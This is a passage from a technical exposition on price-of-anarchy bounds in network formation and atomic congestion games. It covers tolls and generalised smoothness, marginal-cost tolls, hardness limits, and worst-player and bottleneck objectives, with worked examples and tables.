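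$$\left\lfloor \frac{d^2}{4} \right\rfloor \le \alpha, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d < 2\sqrt{\alpha+1}.$$

With a link price of 100, for example, no two players are more than 20 links apart.

In the second deviation, a player drops a link that the network does not need to stay connected. Suppose player $v$ has bought such a link $e$, and $v$ reaches $n_e$ players through $e$ on a fixed choice of shortest paths. Without $e$, $v$ can reach the other end of the link by a detour of length at most $2d$. Dropping the link would therefore save $\alpha$ and add less than $2d$ to each of the $n_e$ distances. Since $v$ keeps the link, $\alpha \le 2d\,n_e$. Different links of $v$ lead to different players, so the $n_e$ add up to at most $n-1$, and $v$ spends at most $2d(n-1)$ on links of this kind.

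At most $n-1$ links are essential for keeping the network connected, and they cost at most $\alpha(n-1)$. The distances add up to at most $d\,n(n-1)$. Altogether,

$$C(s) \le \alpha(n-1) + 3d\,n(n-1).$$

Any connected network needs at least $n-1$ links, and all distances are at least 1, so the optimum costs at least $\alpha(n-1) + n(n-1)$. The ratio is therefore at most $3d$, which is below $6\sqrt{\alpha+1}$ for any number of players.

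Both deviations depend on what the other players have done. To choose a useful new link, a player must know who is far away, and to drop a link safely, the player must know which links are dispensable. When the others randomise, a link that is dispensable in one outcome may be essential in another, so committing to drop it can have an infinite expected cost. The argument therefore covers only pure equilibria. Roughgarden notes that in most network formation models the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is strictly worse than the worst pure one, so a bound that covers both would have to be larger.

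## Objectives that are not the sum of the players' costs

No-deviation inequalities bound the players' costs. If the social cost is not the sum of those costs, the proof also has to relate it to them. Road tolls are the main example. Drivers choose routes by delay plus toll, but the social cost counts only the delay, because a toll just moves money from the drivers to the road's operator.

Suppose each user of resource $e$ pays a toll $\tau_e(x_e)$ when the load is $x_e$. Player $i$ then has the cost

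$$J_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i}\big[c_e(x_e) + \tau_e(x_e)\big],$$

while the social cost is still the total delay $C(s) = \sum_e x_e\,c_e(x_e)$. Rosenthal's argument applies to the tolled costs as well, so a pure equilibrium exists.

### A toll that changes nothing

If the toll on each resource in a game with affine costs equals the delay there, every player's cost doubles in every outcome. Both sides of each no-deviation inequality then double, so the equilibria stay the same. The delays also stay the same, so the worst ratio is still 5/2.

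The smoothness argument gives a larger number. It now needs constants with

$$\sum_i J_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s).$$

For a resource of cost $x$ with $z$ users in $s$ and $y$ users in $s^*$, this requires $2y(z+1) \le \lambda y^2 + \mu z^2$. Doubling the usual constants gives $\lambda = \tfrac{10}{3}$ and $\mu = \tfrac23$, and a bound of 10. It is better to double the pair $(\tfrac{11}{5}, \tfrac15)$, which gave the best bound for some near-equilibria. The bound is then

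$$\frac{22/5}{1 - 2/5} = \frac{22}{3} \approx 7.33.$$

No other choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ gives a better bound. With $y = 1$, the cases $z = 2$ and $z = 3$ require $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 6$ and $\lambda + 9\mu \ge 8$. Adding one third of the first condition to two thirds of the second gives $\lambda + \tfrac{22}{3}\mu \ge \tfrac{22}{3}$, so $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is at least $22/3$.

The proof's first step, $C(s) \le \sum_i J_i(s)$, is loose because the right side is twice the left. After that step, the proof retains only one consequence of the equilibrium condition, that the total delay is at most twice the sum of the hybrid delays. This also holds for near-equilibria in which a player's cost can be up to twice what they could get by switching strategies, and the worst ratio for those is exactly 22/3. Rescaling the players' costs changes the smoothness constants without affecting the equilibrium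 condition.

In this example we could divide the players' costs by 2. More generally, if the players' costs add up to at least $\gamma\,C(s)$ in every outcome $s$, the same proof gives the bound $\lambda/(\gamma - \mu)$, which is 5/2 here. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) uses this observation to show that the ordinary smoothness bound is never exact for games where the players' costs always add up to more than the social cost.

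Rescaling does not repair the argument for most tolls, because the factor by which a toll raises a player's cost depends on how many players share the resource. A flat toll of 1 on a resource of cost $x$ doubles a lone user's cost but raises each player's cost by only a tenth when ten players share the resource. If players receive rebates instead of paying tolls, their costs can add up to less than the total delay, which makes the first step of the proof false.

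### Keeping the equilibrium costs in the condition

Chandan and colleagues avoid the comparison between $C(s)$ and the sum of the players' costs. They call a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-generalised smooth if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i J_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - \sum_i J_i(s) + C(s) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s),$$

with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. If the players' costs add up to the social cost, the second and third terms cancel and the condition is ordinary smoothness.

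The bound follows in one line. At an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to its strategy in the optimum, so the first sum is at least as large as the second. Therefore

$$C(s) \le \sum_i J_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - \sum_i J_i(s) + C(s) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s),$$

and $C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)$. The players' costs enter only through the difference between switching and staying.

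For the doubled costs, the condition on a resource of cost $x$ is $2y(z+1) - 2z^2 + z^2 \le \lambda y^2 + \mu z^2$, or

$$2y(z+1) \le \lambda y^2 + (1+\mu)z^2.$$

Doubling the integer lemma gives $\lambda = \tfrac{10}{3}$ and $1 + \mu = \tfrac23$, so $\mu = -\tfrac13$ and the bound is $\tfrac{10}{3} \div \tfrac43 = \tfrac52$. If we multiply the players' costs by any factor $k > 0$, the constants become $\lambda = \tfrac{5k}{3}$ and $\mu = 1 - \tfrac{2k}{3}$, and the bound is still 5/2. This holds even for $k = \tfrac12$, a rebate of half the delay, where the original argument fails. A fixed entry fee for each player does not change the bound, because it cancels when we subtract a player's current cost from the cost after deviating.

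The proof still extends to learning players. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, the expected value of the first sum is still at least that of the second, and the rest of the proof holds for each outcome separately.

### Computing the exact ratio

We still have to find the best $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for a given toll. Consider one resource with $x$ users in $s$ and $x^*$ in $s^*$, including $t$ players who use it in both. Let $f(x) = c(x) + \tau(x)$ be the cost to each user. When the players switch one at a time, those $t$ players face a load of $x$ on the resource and the other $x^* - t$ face a load of $x+1$. The condition for the resource is therefore

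$$(x^*-t)\,f(x+1) - (x-t)\,f(x) + x\,c(x) \le \lambda\,x^*c(x^*) + \mu\,x\,c(x).$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and writing $\nu = 1/\lambda$ and $\rho = (1-\mu)/\lambda$ turns this into

$$\nu\big[(x^*-t)\,f(x+1) - (x-t)\,f(x)\big] + \rho\,x\,c(x) \le x^*c(x^*).$$

The bound is $1/\rho$, so we maximize $\rho$ by solving a linear program with two unknowns. If every cost function is a combination of a few basic functions, such as 1 and $x$ for affine costs, we need constraints only for the basic functions. For given $x$ and $x^*$, the constraint is linear in $t$, so we need it only at the smallest and largest possible $t$. The number of constraints therefore grows with the square of the number of players.

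The case of two players without tolls shows why $t$ is needed. For $c(x) = x$, a resource with one user in each outcome and no overlap requires $\nu + \rho \le 1$. A resource with two users at the equilibrium and one in the optimum must have $t = 1$, because both players already use it, and this requires $4\rho \le 1 + 2\nu$. The best values are $\nu = \rho = \tfrac12$, which give a ratio of 2, the true worst case for two players. Ignoring the overlap would change the second constraint to $4\rho \le 1 + \nu$ and the bound to 5/2. Chandan and colleagues point out that an earlier program of Bilò's, with about as many constraints, gives 5/2 here because it ignores the overlap.

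The program provably gives the exact worst ratio for any number of players and any tolls of this form. When the ratio is finite, two constraints hold with equality at the best $\nu$ and $\rho$. These two constraints specify a game on two cycles of resources, as in Roughgarden's construction, except that each player's two strategies may now overlap. The weights of the cycles make each player indifferent between the two strategies once the tolls are included.

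The program also gives new results for games without tolls. With polynomial costs of each degree up to 5, five players are enough to reach the worst ratio for any number of players. The standard formula in traffic models multiplies the travel time on an empty road by $1 + 0.15(x/K)^4$, where $x$ is the load and $K$ is the capacity. For this formula, with up to 50 players and capacities from 1 to 50, the worst ratio is about 36.09, compared with a bound of 267.6 for all polynomials of degree 4.

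### Choosing the toll

To find the best toll, we also treat the values $f(1), \dots, f(n)$ as unknowns. They appear multiplied by $\nu$, which would make the program nonlinear. But scaling $f$ does not change the equilibria, so we can set $\nu = 1$.

For two players and a resource of cost $x$, three constraints determine the answer:

$$f(1) \le 1, \qquad f(2) - f(1) + \rho \le 1, \qquad 4\rho - f(2) \le 1.$$

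Adding them gives $5\rho \le 3$, so no toll that depends only on the resource and its load can guarantee a ratio below 5/3. The values $f(1) = 1$ and $f(2) = \tfrac75$ achieve this ratio. Multiplying them by $\tfrac{10}{7}$ gives $\tfrac{10}{7}$ and 2, which corresponds to a toll of $\tfrac37$ for a lone user and no toll when two players share the resource. This toll narrows the gap between the cost of sharing a resource and the cost of using it alone, so players at a bad equilibrium are more willing to switch to an optimal strategy whose resources someone else is using.

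With several basic cost functions, we can solve a separate program for each because the solutions can all use $\nu = 1$. With arbitrary tolls, mixing types of resources can give a worse ratio than using any one type alone. Suppose there are three players, and each user of a road with $x$ users incurs a cost of $x$. The social objective counts this cost as $x$ per user on narrow roads but 1 per user on wide ones. The worst ratio is 2.5 with only narrow roads, 2 with only wide roads and 2.6 with both.

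Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, compare several kinds of toll for polynomial costs. A local toll depends only on the resource's own cost function and perhaps its load. A global toll may also depend on the rest of the network and on the players' options. The table gives the worst ratios of total delay:

| Highest degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best flat local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
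|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

Tolls help even when they are flat, meaning that they do not change with the load. For resources of cost $\alpha x^2 + \beta x + \gamma$, the best flat toll is $3\alpha$, which lowers the worst ratio from 9.58 to 16/3. In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, each player uses three resources at the bad equilibrium and two in the optimum. At the equilibrium, each player is indifferent between these two strategies. Any flat toll that is the same on all resources adds more to the cost of the three-resource strategy, so it removes this equilibrium.

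For affine costs, 2.012 is also the worst ratio without tolls when all resources are identical and each player chooses one from its own list. A local toll treats identical resources alike. Paccagnan and colleagues find that adding one to a known example with this ratio changes neither its equilibrium nor its optimum, so no local toll can guarantee a lower ratio.

### Why marginal-cost tolls can do harm

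The classical toll charges each driver for the delay they impose on others. When players are negligibly small, this makes every equilibrium optimal. In Pigou's network, link A has cost $x$ and a marginal-cost toll of $x$, so drivers compare $2x$ with the constant cost of 1 on link B. They split evenly, as in the optimum.

For players of noticeable size, the marginal-cost toll at load $k$ is

$$\tau(k) = (k-1)\big[c(k) - c(k-1)\big],$$

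the extra delay that one user causes the other $k-1$. The potential of the tolled game is then exactly the total delay, so the optimum is always an equilibrium. But so is any other outcome from which no single move lowers the total delay.

A two-player game shows how marginal-cost tolls can do harm. Resources $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have delay $x$ at load $x$. Player 1 can use $u_1$ alone, or $u_2$ together with a private road of delay 2. Player 2 can use $u_2$ alone, or $u_1$ together with a private road of delay 2. If both take their private roads, each has a delay of 3. Without tolls, a player who switched alone would have a delay of 2, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is the optimum, where each has a delay of 1. The marginal-cost toll on a resource that both players use is 1, which raises the total cost of switching to 3. Neither player then gains by switching, so taking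 the private roads becomes an equilibrium, with three times the optimal delay. No one pays a toll in either equilibrium, and the toll's only effect is to deter players from leaving the worse one.

A formula of Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, puts the flat and the marginal-cost toll on one scale. Suppose players treat a load of $k$ as if it were $1 + r(k-1)$, while society counts $k$. For $r$ between about 0.63 and 2, the worst ratio is

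$$\frac{4r+1}{r+1}.$$

Without tolls, $r = 1$ and the ratio is 5/2. The marginal-cost toll on a resource of cost $x$ makes each player's cost $2k - 1 = 1 + 2(k-1)$, so $r = 2$ and the ratio is 3. A flat toll of 0.6 makes each player's cost $k + 0.6$, which is proportional to $1 + (k-1)/1.6$, so $r \approx 0.63$ and the ratio is about 2.15, the lowest possible with a flat toll.

The comparison depends on the worst game for each number of players. Paccagnan and colleagues note an earlier result that marginal-cost tolls do become optimal if the network stays fixed while the number of players grows.

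### The limit for any toll

Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, show that better tolls than the global ones in the table are out of reach for efficient computation. If every resource has the same cost function $c$, and $x\,c(x)$ is convex, it is NP-hard to find an outcome whose total delay is within a factor smaller than

$$\sup_{x \ge 1}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[P\,c(P)]}{x\,c(x)}$$

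of the optimum. The supremum runs over whole numbers $x$, and $P$ is a Poisson random variable with mean $x$. This is approximately the load that results when many players independently choose a resource with small probabilities that add up to $x$. For $c(x) = x$, the fraction is $(x^2+x)/x^2 = 1 + 1/x$, which is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals 2. For polynomials up to degree 4, the factors are 2, 5, 15 and 52.

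Paccagnan and Gairing also give efficiently computable taxes that guarantee these ratios, even for coarse correlated equilibria. Unless P = NP, no efficiently computable taxes can guarantee better ratios for these equilibria, because with such taxes one could simulate no-regret players and efficiently find better outcomes than the hardness result allows. With the right taxes, selfish players therefore do as well in the worst case as players who follow the instructions of the best efficient algorithm.

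Many networks allow a lower ratio. If the part of the delay that grows with load makes up at most a share $q$ of a lone user's delay on every resource, taxes can bring the worst ratio for affine costs down to $1 + q$, which is 1.1 when $q = 0.1$.

### The highest player cost

A planner may care most about the worst-off player. The social cost, with no tolls, is then $M(s) = \max_i C_i(s)$. The makespan of a scheduling game is an example. The proofs for machines used the fact that each job needs only one machine, whereas in a general congestion game a player's cost is a sum over many resources.

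The simplest approach goes through the total cost, which lies between $M$ and $n$ times $M$ for $n$ players. Let $s^*$ now be an outcome with the smallest highest cost. The 5/2 proof compares an equilibrium with any other outcome, so for affine costs

$$M(s) \le C(s) \le \tfrac52\,C(s^*) \le \tfrac52\,n\,M(s^*).$$

The first inequality is exact only if one player bears the whole cost at the equilibrium, and the last only if all players have equal costs in $s^*$. If all players have equal costs within each outcome, the true ratio is at most 5/2 and the estimate is too large by a factor of $n$.

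Christodoulou and Koutsoupias recover this factor completely when all players have the same list of strategies. They use only the inequalities of the player with the highest cost, say player 1. This player could switch to any of the $n$ strategies in $s^*$. For resources of cost $x$, adding up these $n$ inequalities and applying the integer lemma gives

$$n\,M(s) \le \sum_e x^*_e(x_e+1) \le \tfrac53\,C(s^*) + \tfrac13\,C(s) \le \tfrac52\,C(s^*) \le \tfrac52\,n\,M(s^*).$$

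The third step uses the 5/2 bound on the total cost. The factor $n$ now appears on both sides, and $M(s) \le \tfrac52 M(s^*)$.

Their examples reach a ratio of $(5n+1)/(2n+2)$, which approaches 5/2 as $n$ grows. For three players the ratio is 2. Take six resources $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1, b_2, b_3$ of cost $x$ and four more that form a separate strategy. Every player may choose a pair $\{a_j, b_j\}$, all the $a$ resources, all the $b$ resources or the separate strategy. In the optimum, each player has its own pair and a cost of 2. At the bad equilibrium, player 1 uses the separate strategy at a cost of 4, while player 2 uses all the $a$ resources and player 3 uses all the $b$ resources, each at a cost of 3. If player 1 switched to a pair, it would share both resources and still have a cost of 4. If player 2 switched to a pair, it would share only the $b$ resource, for a cost of $1 + 2 = 3$. Player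 3 would likewise share only the $a$ resource and have a cost of 3.

### When players have different options

If the lists differ, player 1 may have only one useful deviation, to its own strategy $s^*_1$. The no-deviation inequality is

$$M(s) \le \sum_{e \in s^*_1}(x_e + 1) = \sum_{e \in s^*_1} x_e + |s^*_1|.$$

The number of resources $|s^*_1|$ is at most player 1's cost in $s^*$, and so at most $M(s^*)$. The remaining sum depends on how many others use these resources at the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias bound it with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the total cost:

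$$\Big(\sum_{e \in s^*_1} x_e\Big)^2 \le |s^*_1|\sum_{e \in s^*_1} x_e^2 \le |s^*_1|\,C(s) \le M(s^*)\cdot\tfrac52\,n\,M(s^*).$$

Taking the square root gives

$$M(s) \le \left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac52 n}\right) M(s^*).$$

For 100 players this is about 16.8, compared with 250 from the simple estimate.

The following network shows that the order of growth is correct. One traveller must pass through $k$ stages in a row, and each stage has $k-1$ local players who travel only through that stage. Each stage has one short link of cost $x$ and $k-1$ separate detours, each made of $k$ such links.

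| | Traveller's cost | Each local player's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the short links | $k^2$ | $k$ | $k^3$ |
| Local players use separate detours | $k$ | $k$ | $k^3 - k^2 + k$ |

When everyone uses the short links, each link has $k$ users. A detour would also cost $k$, so no player gains by moving and the outcome is an equilibrium. The highest cost is $k$ times its optimal value, and the game has $n = k^2 - k + 1$ players, so the ratio is about $\sqrt n$. With $k = 10$ there are 91 players, and the traveller's cost is 100 instead of 10, but the total cost is only 10 per cent higher than in the better outcome. A good bound on the total cost therefore doesn't rule out a very bad result for one player, whose losses at the separate stages add up.

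For costs of $x^p$, a similar network with $k^p$ stages gives a ratio of order $n^{p/(p+1)}$, while the best general upper bound in the paper is of order $n$. If all players have the same list of strategies, the ratio again has a bound that depends only on $p$. Restricting the network can also lower the ratio. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) shows that it is at most 2 for linear costs on a ring, even if players have different origins and destinations.

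### The largest load on any link

A network operator may instead want to keep the largest load on any link low. *Bottleneck Routing Games with Low Price of Anarchy* (2010) gives a game in which this differs sharply from what the players pay. There are $k$ players with the same origin and destination, a direct link of cost $x$, and $k-1$ separate paths of $k$ such links each. If all players use the direct link, each has a cost of $k$, and any other path would also cost $k$. If only one player uses the direct link and the others take separate paths, no link has more than one user. For ten players, the table compares the equilibrium with the optimum for each social cost:

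| Social cost | All on the direct link | Optimum for this social cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 75 | 1.33 |
| Highest player cost | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest load on a link | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The total cost is lowest when five players use the direct link and the other five take separate paths. The equilibrium has a total cost one third higher. It minimizes the cost to the worst-off player, but its largest load is as high as possible. The players' no-deviation inequalities compare one link of load 10 with ten links of load 1, which cost the same to a player who adds up the loads. The paper therefore changes the players' costs so that the ratio of the largest load at equilibrium to the smallest achievable largest load grows only polylogarithmically with the size of the game.
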